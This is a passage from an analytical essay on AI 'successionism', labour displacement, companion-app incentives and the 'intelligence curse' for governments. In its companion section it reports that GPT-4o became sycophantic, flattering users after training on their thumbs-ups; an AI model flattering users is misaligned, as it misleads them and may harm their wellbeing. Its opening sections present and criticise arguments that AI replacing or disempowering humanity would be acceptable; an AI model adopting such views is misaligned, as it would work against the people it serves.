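Patel makes a related point against the "offspring" argument. Nazis were human, he says, and people who knew the next generation would be Nazis would hesitate to hand them power, so kinship doesn't determine whether a successor is good.

People alive today also haven't agreed to succession. Ruxandra Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia, and that respondents didn't find these visions desirable. One poll in one country is limited evidence about what humanity wants, but successionists have no evidence that people consent. Sutton himself told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to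 reconcile with his advice not to resist succession, since a change is voluntary only if people can refuse it.

Finally, nobody can bring humanity back if replacing it turns out to be a mistake, whereas an AI that is a worthy successor in 2040 will presumably still be one in 2140. A utilitarian might object that a century's delay wastes an enormous amount of possible happiness. But Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whom Hendrycks criticises, concluded in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. So even someone who wants AIs to fill the universe has a strong reason to wait until it's much clearer what they are.

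### Is Hendrycks fair to his opponents?

Hendrycks divides successionists into accelerationists, who think greater intelligence will and should prevail, as in evolution, and utilitarians, who might prefer a universe of blissful AIs to one of moderately happy people. He considers the utilitarians more dangerous because they sound kind and have more influence at AI companies.

He is mostly fair to the accelerationists, though his passage on them leaves out Sutton's wish for change to be voluntary. He quotes Sutton as saying that human extinction would "be OK" if people really were "holding the universe back", which is consistent with what Sutton told Patel.

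The treatment of utilitarians is weaker. Hendrycks cites estimates by a single researcher, Andrew Critch of Berkeley, that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter, and about 10% because AI will be morally superior. Hendrycks treats the 10% as utilitarians, but someone who isn't a utilitarian could also think AI will be morally superior, for example because they expect it to be more honest or more just than people.

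Some of his evidence about particular people concerns whom they have lived with or married. He mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who is now a strategist at the company and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But Karnofsky's essays treat AI defeating humanity as a disaster to prevent. Karnofsky helped found the main organisations of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that Hendrycks describes as aligned with utilitarianism. The person who opened the forum discussion found the essay well-informed, but a commenter replied that effective altruists worry about human extinction almost obsessively. Another point in the discussion was that a utilitarian could want humans to stay in charge, because AIs might be incapable of wellbeing or might suffer.

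Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. His more careful claim is that they might accept a risk of it, and here he has a point. With invented numbers, let a future in which people stay safely in charge be worth 1. Let an AI civilisation be worth 10,000, with a 50% chance that the attempt kills everyone and leaves nothing of value. The gamble is worth

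0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000,

so a strict utilitarian who had only these options would take it.

In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which AIs receive 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian would lose only a ten-thousandth of the value, and people could still be far richer than today. This makes the views Shulman and Bostrom explore look much less murderous than Hendrycks's title implies. However, the compromise works only if somebody can guarantee the human share, and Hendrycks doubts that anybody could control events so precisely. He is right that strict utilitarianism can recommend taking risks with humanity, but he hasn't shown that the people building AI are strict utilitarians.

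His remedy also goes too far. He thinks that once AI can do most AI research, the US government might block the influence of "utilitarian insider threats" at the companies. The government would do better to regulate what companies build than to vet engineers for their moral philosophy. Such vetting would police belief, and the government would have trouble telling committed utilitarians from people with a passing interest in utilitarianism.

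### Replacing people and ruling them

Émile Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's visions of the future, distinguishes replacing humanity from disempowering it. *AI 2040* is an example of disempowerment because, as Torres describes the scenario, humanity willingly hands all power to "virtuous" superintelligences.

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres also argues that the word "successionism" hides a larger group of people who reject rule by alien machines but still want posthumans to take over from the species, provided that these are transformed versions of ourselves, such as minds uploaded to computers. This correction is useful because a rule against replacing humans with AI might not cover replacing them with uploads.

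Torres applies the distinction less convincingly to Alexander, who wrote in October 2026 that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would consign people to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Many readers thought he was advocating disempowerment. Torres considers him a "pro-extinctionist", but the plan Torres describes would transform only "those who want to be transformed". The species would survive unless everyone volunteered or was pressured to volunteer.

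The dispute over Elon Musk's "biological bootloader" post concerns the same distinction. In 2014 Musk wrote that he hoped humanity was not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence. According to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), his new post presents that outcome as a possible success while keeping his concerns about safety. The psychologist Gary Marcus concluded that Musk "is ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball, who works for Musk's competitor OpenAI, took him to mean that people are building a successor species. Zhou thought he was calling the bootloader's role a good fate for humanity, which is compatible with either replacement or disempowerment.

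In context, the post looks slightly more casual. Pearl (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* that a day earlier, following an executive order by Donald Trump, Musk had announced he would say "SI" instead of "AI". He wrote the bootloader post in reply to a user who remarked that Musk had been saying "SI" since 2014, and he didn't mention what happens to people afterwards. A computer's bootloader normally stays on the disk after handing over control, so the metaphor, taken literally, fits disempowerment better than extinction. One sentence is weak evidence, but Musk did describe as success something he once hoped to avoid. According to Astral Codex Ten, he answered "Well, yes, I am pro-human" when Page called him a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party in 2015.

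### Species membership or consent

A standard can forbid replacement without denying that AIs or animals have interests. Recognising their interest in not suffering is a much smaller step than granting them a right to inherit the world. Many countries punish cruelty to animals without giving animals political representation, and a legislature could likewise require companies to investigate whether their models can suffer. Some US states have pursued bans on legal personhood for AI, but a ban on replacement does not depend on them.

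Sutton's remark about slavery remains a problem, because people who kept conscious AIs as tools forever might be doing something dreadful. The safest answer is to avoid building AIs that are likely to be conscious until people know what they would owe such AIs, since nobody can enslave a being that was never created. A utilitarian may regret the happiness that being would have had, but this doesn't give anyone a right to replace the people already here.

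The simplest rule would be based on species membership and would forbid anyone from bringing about a world without human beings. It would protect infants and future generations, who can't speak for themselves, and no argument about superior minds could weaken it. But an AI that kept ten thousand people in a reserve would comply. The rule would also forbid people from gradually and freely changing themselves into something else, and its defenders would have to explain why the species boundary matters so much.

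A rule based on consent would forbid replacing people without their agreement. It avoids the charge of speciesism, because the same principle would forbid humans from wiping out an existing population of conscious AIs. Sutton should be able to accept the rule, given what he says about voluntary change.

The main difficulty is deciding whose agreement is enough. A majority can't consent to a minority's death, so each person would have to agree to their own replacement. With more than eight billion people alive, that rule would in practice be a ban. This seems right for any plan that involves killing, but it works less well for slow decline. If people came to prefer AI companions and each couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and eight billion people would become about a million in thirteen generations, or roughly four centuries. Humanity could die out this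 way without anyone having consented to more than the size of their own family. Persuasive AIs might also talk people into agreeing, and people not yet born can't agree to anything.

The better standard is therefore probably consent, with a limit on what the living may consent to. People could change their own bodies and minds or decide not to have children, but no generation could authorise a step that would prevent later ones from remaining human if they wished. This standard fits the priority on being able to change course, and it doesn't require believing that human minds are the best possible.

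The rule should also cover risk, whatever the developer's motive. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, but he also mentioned other motives, such as money and the fear that someone else will build it first, according to the record on openparliament.ca. If a company believes its next system has a one in ten chance of killing everyone and builds it anyway, it is risking people's lives without their consent, even if all its engineers care about humanity.

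## Market incentives to replace workers and hold users' attention

Far more people build AI to make money than to give humanity a successor, and Harris bases his argument about jobs on where that money can come from. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says that subscriptions at $20 a month wouldn't repay the money and debt the companies have taken on, even if everybody paid, and that advertising wouldn't either. That leaves the "$50 trillion labor economy", so he concludes that the companies must be aiming at replacement, in which AI does a job in place of a person, rather than augmentation, in which AI makes the person more productive.

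Harris gives no figure for the investment, so checking his arithmetic requires rough assumptions. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated in 2025 that AI data centres would need $5.2 trillion in investment by 2030. If the owners want to recover a quarter of that each year, because chips wear out quickly and investors expect a profit, they need to earn about $1.3 trillion a year on top of running costs. Harris's figure of $50 trillion for the world's wage bill is about right, since world output is a little over $100 trillion and roughly half of it pays for labour.

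| Possible source of revenue | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| 1 billion people pay $20 a month | $0.24 trillion |
| 8 billion people pay $20 a month | $1.92 trillion |
| AI companies win all the world's advertising | about $1 trillion |
| AI makes all workers 10% more productive, and AI companies keep a quarter of the gain | $1.25 trillion |
| AI does a quarter of all paid work, at a tenth of the wage | $1.25 trillion |

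Eight billion subscribers would in theory be enough, so Harris is wrong about "everybody", but a billion is more realistic and would bring in less than a fifth of the target. He is therefore probably right that the companies need money from the workplace. That doesn't mean they need to replace anyone, because augmenting workers on a large scale could repay them about as well. Aguirre argues on the Keep The Future Human site that AI confined to tools would still be "an enormous industry".

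AI companies also couldn't earn the full $50 trillion, because employers will switch to AI only if it costs less than the worker, and competition among AI companies will push the price down further. If AI cost half the wage, it would have to take over 5% of paid work to bring in $1.25 trillion. At a tenth of the wage, it would have to take over 25%. Harris's prediction therefore becomes more plausible as AI gets cheaper.

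This doesn't show what the companies will choose. They will seek more revenue than they need to repay their debts, so if AI that replaces workers earns more than AI that augments them, they have a reason to pursue it even if they don't need the extra money. But they may not earn even the revenue they need, just as many investors in Britain's railway boom of the 1840s lost money.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

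Economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks. A bank teller counts cash, answers questions and sells loans, and a machine may take over only the counting. In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's 2018 model, automation displaces workers from a task, which lowers demand for their labour. Automation also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more and employers want more of the work that people still do. Over time, people find new tasks that they do better than machines.

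With cash machines, the first two effects nearly cancelled out. The economist James Bessen found that the average American urban bank branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by 43%. That left about 18.6 tellers for every 20 before (13 × 1.43). New tasks matter more over longer periods. David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940.

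Automation hurts workers most when the machine is only slightly cheaper than they are. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. For example, an automated phone menu may annoy callers and cost a company nearly as much as the clerks it replaces. The clerks lose their jobs, and the savings are too small to create many other jobs.

New tasks would protect workers much less against AGI, since it could learn them too. Harris asks whether humans or AIs will retrain faster. He mentions "arm farms" in Los Angeles, where people strap cameras to their heads and fold laundry so that robots can learn from the recordings. This new work will disappear if the robots learn to do the folding. Harris accepts that people will still want human nurses. Sam Harris adds actors and athletes, but estimates that jobs where people will insist on a human make up only about 1% of employment.

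Whether AI augments or replaces workers also depends on whether one looks at a single worker or the whole workforce. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%. This augments the individual agent, but if customers have no more problems than before, the company can solve them all with 13% fewer agents (1 ÷ 1.15 is 0.87), using the software to replace the rest.

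Augmentation can also hurt workers who keep their jobs. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete*, describes a member of a technical team who gives Claude the problems that have stumped his colleagues and gets impressive solutions within minutes. He doesn't mind having the solutions, but his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority, and he feels interchangeable. The team is more productive, but his expertise is worth less because any of his colleagues could have asked Claude.

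### Why markets may replace too many workers

Replacing some workers, such as lift operators, is good for almost everyone, but several economists argue that markets replace more workers than they should. Acemoglu's most concrete reason is that the United States taxes labour more heavily than equipment and software. With Restrepo and Andrea Manera, he estimated in 2020 that labour was taxed at 25% or more, and equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

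A hypothetical example shows how this leads to waste. An hour of a worker's time costs the employer $30, of which the government takes $6 and the worker gets $24. A machine does the same work for $27 and is not taxed. The employer saves $3 by using the machine, but the government loses $6. Even if the worker is just as happy at home, the country is $3 worse off, because it has used $27 worth of machinery to avoid $24 worth of work.

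Taxing labour and machines more evenly would remove this incentive, but Acemoglu and his co-authors calculated that the best tax system would raise employment by only about 4%. That increase is worth having, though it wouldn't stop the kind of change Harris predicts.

Brynjolfsson thinks the problem begins earlier, with what researchers try to build. In "The Turing Trap" (2022), he argues that AI researchers have treated matching human performance as the measure of success since Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to test whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Employers also find it easier to replace a person with a machine than to redesign the work around both. As AI becomes more like people, it replaces them more easily. He calls this a trap because workers lose the bargaining power to demand anything different as their wages fall. He also thinks that automating existing work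 wastes AI's potential to do new things. If robots had done every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of pots and tunics but still no vaccines.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz want governments to use subsidies, taxes and patent rules to steer innovation towards technologies that raise demand for workers, especially low-paid ones. Their reason holds even if taxes are neutral and researchers are unbiased. Suppose a machine adds $10 million to national output but also shifts $50 million from workers to owners, while an alternative tool adds $8 million and leaves wages alone. If the government could move the $50 million back at no cost, everyone could be better off with the machine. If moving it costs $5 million in administration and discouraged investment, the machine's net gain is only $5 million and the tool is better, but a company choosing between them has no reason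 to consider that cost.

Steering requires officials to recognise such technologies in advance, which the customer-support study suggests will be hard. It also works only while a person with a good tool can do something that AI alone can't do as well or as cheaply. Korinek and Stiglitz recognise this limit, and expect the best aim for steering to shift towards what people get from work besides pay.

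### What happens to the wage

A common reply to Harris draws on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, it can't do everything at once, so it is still worth leaving some work to people. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss a version of this reply in which people are like ants beside an AGI. The AGI might still benefit from trading with the ants because its time has other uses.

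An example with invented prices shows what this reply gets right. An hour of computing can earn $60 designing drugs or $30 checking invoices, and a person can check invoices exactly as well in an hour. Because computing is scarce, nobody will give up $60 to get $30, so the invoices go to a person, who can earn the full $30.

Then companies build many more data centres, until an extra hour of computing earns only $5 elsewhere. A firm with invoices to check can now rent that hour for $5, so it won't pay a person more than that to do the same work. Ricardo's principle still holds, because the person can still find work checking invoices. But it guarantees only that people are worth hiring at some wage, which may be too low to live on. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in some tasks after the tractor arrived, but that work was worth less than the cost of feeding them.

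A worker whose wage falls from $30 an hour to $5 isn't necessarily worse off, because AI will also make many things cheaper. Suppose a day's necessities originally cost $120, or four hours' work. At $5 an hour, the worker is better off only if the same necessities now cost less than $20. If they cost $15, they take three hours to earn. But if $60 of the original $120 was rent, which doesn't fall, and the rest drops by 90% to $6, the necessities cost $66 and take more than 13 hours to earn.

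Restrepo, a Yale economist who has sat on an advisory council at Anthropic since May 2025, works out the long-run version of this example in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computing can eventually do every kind of work at some finite cost, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He separates "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, such as producing energy and moving goods, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality, the arts and perhaps academic economics. If only people could do some kind of bottleneck work, its price would rise as the rest of the economy grew, until automating it became profitable. So AI ends up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but they can't charge more for it than the cost of the computing that would replace them.

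Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages, measured in what they can buy, end up at least as high as before AGI. In his proof, he imagines sending a representative 1% of workers to a zone without AGI, where they produce things in the old way and earn what they used to. In a competitive economy, somebody would set up this zone if its output were worth more than what those workers produce now. If nobody can gain by doing so, the workers must already earn at least as much as they did before AGI.

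The proof concerns workers as a group, so an invoice checker could still lose badly while a plumber gained. It also assumes that computing and labour are the only scarce inputs. If data centres bid up the price of land and electricity, the people in the zone can't afford to live as they did. Restrepo acknowledges this and replies that people also own the land, so wages and rents together would still rise, but tenants who own no land wouldn't receive any of those rents.

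Restrepo finds that how workers fare during the transition depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, total wages rise steadily and people move between tasks gradually. If the limit is know-how, companies automate each task as soon as someone works out how. Workers' pay can then stay high or even rise, but it drops suddenly once AI learns the last task they depend on.

### Lower wages and a lower labour share

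People often treat falling wages and a falling labour share (the fraction of national income paid for work) as the same thing, but wages can rise while the share collapses. In the simplest case in Restrepo's model, where all work is bottleneck work and AI can do all of it, output is

*A* × (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the amount of computing, *H* is the amount it would take to replicate everyone's work, and *A* is what a unit of computing produces. Total wages are *A* × *H*, and the labour share is *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*). If *H* is 1 and *Q* grows from 1 to 99, the labour share falls from 50% to 1%, yet total wages don't change at all. The additional income goes to whoever owns the computers.

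Restrepo's figures suggest this could take a while. He puts the world's computing at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains therefore have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all those computers, so computing would have to double 13 to 23 times before the labour share fell to half. The estimates are very rough, and AI may need much less computing than a brain does for the same work. But his result concerns the long run, and it doesn't support the deadline of 12 to 24 months that Harris gave in April 2026.

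Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel argue in "Capital in the 22nd Century" (2025) that once machines can fully substitute for workers, almost all income will go to owners of capital, and mostly to those who were richest at the start, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. If one family has $1 million growing at 10% a year and another has $10,000 growing at 5%, the first begins 100 times richer and is about 400 times richer after thirty years. Trammell and Patel propose steeply progressive taxes on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners can't avoid the taxes by moving it. Their forecast depends on the gap in returns lasting for generations, and on rich families not spending or giving away most of what they earn. Restrepo mentions another remedy, which is to treat computing as a public resource and share out the returns.

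A collapse in labour's share of income doesn't harm people's welfare if wages hold up or they have other income, but it matters much more for disempowerment. Restrepo takes his title from the observation that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in an AGI economy "we would not be missed". In his simple formula, if labour earns 1% of income, a strike by every worker on Earth would reduce output by 1%. Public ownership of computing could replace the lost income, but it would not restore workers' ability to threaten a strike.

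### The races for attention and attachment

In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a May 2026 podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre lists the drive to automate work as one of several races, alongside those for attention, attachment and superintelligence. Companies racing for attention compete for users' time, which they can sell to advertisers, while those racing for attachment compete to have users feel close to their products and confide in them. *Whose Game Are You Playing?*, a newsletter by Cory Garfin, quotes the Center for Humane Technology's warning that AI companions can "hack the attachment system" through which people form bonds.

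The race for users' attention and the race for their attachment reward slightly different products. Advertisers pay for users' time, so a company funded by advertising wants long conversations. Under a flat subscription, long conversations use more computing but bring in no extra revenue, so the ideal customer talks briefly and is too attached to cancel. Moving from advertising to subscriptions would therefore weaken the race for attention but not necessarily the race for attachment.

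Competition normally improves products because customers leave bad ones. It works less well when a product pleases users now but harms them slowly. A user can tell at once whether a reply was pleasant, but not whether a year of such replies has made them lonelier. Jasmine Sun's *AI friends too cheap to meter* gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became sycophantic because OpenAI trained it partly on users' thumbs-ups. Users approved of flattering replies, so training produced more of them, which could happen without anyone at the company intending it. OpenAI withdrew that version within days, in April 2025, so companies can act against this incentive. But when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o that August, so many users objected that it brought the model back for paying customers.

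Companion apps have a harder conflict of interest. In *Love in the Time of Algorithms*, Chris von Csefalvay points out that a really helpful companion might encourage its user to make friends and depend on it less, which he calls "commercially suicidal". He may be overstating this, since tutors and physiotherapists also work towards losing their clients and live off recommendations, though someone who has got over their loneliness may not want to mention the chatbot that helped. In *AI Companion Piece*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects companies that need to raise money for computing to choose whichever version maximises engagement and profit, but he leaves open whether bad products will drive out good ones.

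Experiments on social media support the point that using a product doesn't prove it benefits the user. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in 2022 that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spend on social media. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks if their classmates stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. Many students were using TikTok mainly because the others were. This effect should be weaker for AI companions, because people without one aren't cut off from what their peers are doing.

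### Character.AI

Character.AI, founded in 2021 by two former Google engineers, let users talk to invented characters and imitations of real people. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites the company's figure of 20,000 queries a second, a fifth of Google Search's volume. It also cites a 2023 report that users spent four times as long on Character.AI as on ChatGPT. Carl Miller, writing in UnHerd, makes the difference look larger by comparing two hours a day on Character.AI with 14 minutes on ChatGPT, but the second figure is for a single session. He attributes the gap to ChatGPT being meant to help with a problem the user cares about, whereas Character.AI "wants you to care about the AI itself".

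In *Engineered for Attachment*, Mishra (2025) reports that the researchers Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay identified two features of the product that encourage this. Dishonest anthropomorphism is design that exploits people's tendency to see human qualities in things that lack them. Emulated empathy is simulated emotional understanding that misleads users about what they are talking to. Both can also comfort people. Kirk and colleagues report that some users say their companions ease loneliness, and cite research in which a companion helped prevent suicide.

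In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, blaming its chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that users have a right to hear what the chatbot says. Harris describes this as claiming that the AI is a legal person, but a listener's right doesn't require the speaker to be a person. In May 2025 the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage of the case. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, 2025) cites a Common Sense Media estimate that 52% of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month.

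In October 2025, facing several such lawsuits, the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with several of the families, including the Florida boy's mother. Harming users can therefore eventually have consequences for the company that change what it offers. This is mixed evidence for Harris's argument. Outside pressure did override the incentive to build attachment in minors, but the ban came about a year after the Florida lawsuit and left the incentive to build attachment in adults unchanged.

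### How far social media is a precedent

Harris says that "literally everything" he and his colleagues predicted about social media came true, including "the most anxious and depressed generation in our lifetimes". The evidence is much better for his claim about how the products would work than for his claim about their effects. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some volunteers chronological Facebook and Instagram feeds instead of the usual ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which fits Harris's account of what companies designed the feeds to do. But after three months their political views were no less polarised than other users'.

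Researchers also disagree about the effects on mental health. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about a fifth as much as losing a job does. Their study is probably better evidence of cause and effect, since any link in the surveys may arise because unhappy teenagers go online more. But it covers Facebook from 2004 to 2006, before it had most of the features Harris blames. A small average effect can also hide severe harm to a few people, which is the main worry about AI companions.

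The precedent therefore gives good reason to expect AI companies to build products that hold attention if doing so is profitable, but only moderate reason to expect a mental health disaster as a result. It provides almost no evidence about jobs, because Facebook never tried to do its users' work for them.

### A critique of growth and a defence of markets

If incentives are the problem, one response is to change the economy that creates them. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth is unlikely to serve human wellbeing. They belong to the post-growth school, whose members want rich countries to stop treating GDP growth as a goal. They instead recommend "satisficing", which means meeting several needs well enough, within environmental limits, without maximising any one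 of them.

Their most interesting evidence compares job satisfaction with estimates of automation risk across 417 occupations. Estimates from 2013 suggested that the easiest jobs to automate were those people found least satisfying. With estimates from 2023, that relationship weakens or reverses, and the threatened jobs include teaching and therapy. Some of the change may reflect differences in measurement, since the two sets of estimates have different authors and methods, and a job can be highly exposed to AI without disappearing. Still, the evidence undermines the hope that AI will mostly take over work people don't want.

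O'Neill and colleagues propose a job guarantee, caps on the resources that data centres use, and a preference for tools over AI agents that act on their own. They would also turn the main AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits. The job guarantee would address the worry about lost purpose better than a basic income, but it wouldn't restore workers' bargaining power if the economy didn't need the jobs. Nor does non-profit status reliably stop AI laboratories from racing each other. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm four years later, largely because it needed more money for computing.

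Their argument also has a gap, because a company's profit motive doesn't automatically become its AI's goal. They say that developing AGI in a growth economy would mean training the AI itself to pursue exponential growth. But a company that wants to grow can train a model to answer medical questions accurately, just as a profit-seeking airline can train careful pilots. The profit motive does affect what companies build and how carefully they test it, which is enough to support most of the paper's worries.

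*The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view. Messer argues that people who warn about AI are selling something, though the same could be said of him, since he co-founded the AI company Collective[i]. His better argument is that the predicted job losses haven't happened. American unemployment stayed low through the first three quarters of 2026, and radiologists, whom many people expected AI to replace first, have more work than they can handle. He adds that earlier technologies created more jobs than they destroyed, as when the car industry came to employ more Americans than the horse economy had.

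This is strong evidence against the claim that mass unemployment would have begun by now. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because the car industry needed people to build and repair cars. Low unemployment also doesn't distinguish Messer's forecast from Restrepo's. In the version of Restrepo's model where know-how is scarce, a radiologist's pay can keep rising as long as AI can't do some essential part of the job.

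## When governments no longer depend on their people

A government that depends on taxes has a reason to want its citizens healthy, educated and employed. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), the essay series behind Harris's claim about political power, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could remove this reason. They think powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those organisations' power by voting or revolting. States built schools, roads and reliable courts partly because these made citizens more productive, which raised tax revenue. In their account, once AI does the same work more cheaply, states will get their revenue from the companies that own and use it. Spending on citizens will then earn the treasury very little, so states will cut it, and citizens without wages will have few ways to resist.

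Drago and Laine accept that Enlightenment ideas and growing wealth also made states kinder, and they expect AI to increase wealth. They also accept that parents will keep wanting human teachers, but argue that this won't help if nobody has a reason to fund schools.

Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to end up poorer and worse governed than expected. Political scientists call a state that gets most of its revenue from such resources a rentier state. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to pump the oil, guard it and administer the country.

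### What states still need from people

In fiscal year 2024 the US federal government raised about $4.9 trillion. According to the Congressional Budget Office, 49% came from individual income tax, 35% from payroll taxes and 11% from corporate income tax. Payroll taxes fall on wages, but individual income tax also falls on dividends and capital gains. If about two thirds of individual income tax comes from wages, which is a rough assumption, taxes on work supply about 68% of federal revenue (35% + ⅔ × 49%). To replace that revenue, corporate tax would have to bring in about seven times what it does now.

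Harris makes the change sound closer than this. In The Singju Post's transcript, he imagines AI providing 50% or 70% of GDP growth within a couple of years, and concludes that governments won't need people for tax revenue. But growth is a small part of GDP. If an economy grows by 3% a year and AI provides 70% of that growth, AI accounts for only 2% of output after one year and 18% after ten. Growth might speed up, but taxing 2% of the economy wouldn't raise enough to fund a government.

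Drago and Laine propose a better indicator, the source of a government's revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They say the curse will be taking hold when other countries' budgets start to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's. But Norway is one of the best-governed countries in the world, so this indicator can show that a government depends less on its workers, but not that it neglects them.

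Governments also need people to fight for them. Drago and Laine cite research by McInnes and colleagues on ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power spread more widely. Autonomous weapons might concentrate power again.

Recent history suggests that the number of soldiers matters less than this implies. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945, or 9% of its population, and has about 1.3 million today, or 0.4%. Its spending on pensions and health care grew enormously over the same period. Soldiers' ability to refuse orders probably matters more. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A general with enough obedient drones wouldn't have needed those troops. Civil servants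 have a similar power because governments need them to collect taxes and keep the electricity on. A government that could run its offices with AI would have less to fear from officials who thought its orders were illegal.

### A budget with and without voters

To see how the loss of tax revenue might affect spending, suppose a government taxes all income and profits at 30%, has $1 billion to spend, and cares only about revenue. The figures are invented.

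| Use of $1 billion | Rise in incomes or profits | Tax at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | $3 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Data centres, before capable AI | $1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Data centres, with capable AI | $4 billion | $1.2 billion |

Before capable AI, schools bring in three times as much revenue as data centres. Afterwards, data centres bring in $0.3 billion more than schools, even though the schools are as good as before. The gap grows if AI also lowers educated people's wages. If the same schooling raised incomes by only $0.5 billion, the treasury would get back $0.15 billion.

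But the government may not have to choose. A data centre that adds $4 billion to profits leaves its owners $2.8 billion after tax, so private investors would pay for it. The government could collect the other $1.2 billion and still fund schools. Data centres and schools would compete directly only if both needed something that is hard to expand quickly, such as electricity, or if countries had to subsidise data centres to attract them. In this example, the government loses a motive for funding schools but can afford them more easily.

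It is also odd that this government ever considered schools, since they cost $1 billion and returned $0.9 billion. Real governments have other motives, and in a democracy one of them is staying in office. Suppose ministers value winning the next election as much as $10 billion of revenue, and choosing data centres over schools would raise their chance of losing by 10 percentage points. Data centres are then worth

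$1.2 billion − 0.1 × $10 billion = $0.2 billion,

and schools, at $0.9 billion, win easily. In fact ministers would choose schools if neglecting them raised the risk of defeat by anything over 3 points. If schooling returned only $0.15 billion in tax, the threshold would be 10.5 points. Voters would therefore have to care more about schools as AI improved, but their votes would count whether or not they paid any tax.

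Most pensioners, for example, no longer work and none will be drafted, yet the United States spent about $1.5 trillion on Social Security in fiscal year 2024, far more than on defence. Many voters feel that pensioners have earned the money, and pensioners vote in large numbers. Revenue alone doesn't explain what democracies spend. The harder question is whether a government with its own source of income stays democratic.

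### The evidence from oil

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of what happens when governments depend less on their people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. He tested whether a country's reliance on oil exports predicted its score five years later, after allowing for its income, its earlier score, the size of its Muslim population and whether it belonged to the OECD. He estimated that oil lowered the score of a country as reliant on it as Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the theory of the rentier state, because farming employs many people and sends less money directly to the government.

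The effect was much weaker in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 a year, Ross's model predicted that a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93. At an average income of $8,000, the same field would lower it by only 0.16.

Ross also tested whether oil hinders democracy by letting governments tax less. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. So taxation may explain part of oil's effect, but apparently not most of it. The test also fits the intelligence curse imperfectly, because its measure of taxation doesn't distinguish a government that lives on taxing AI companies from one that lives on taxing its people.

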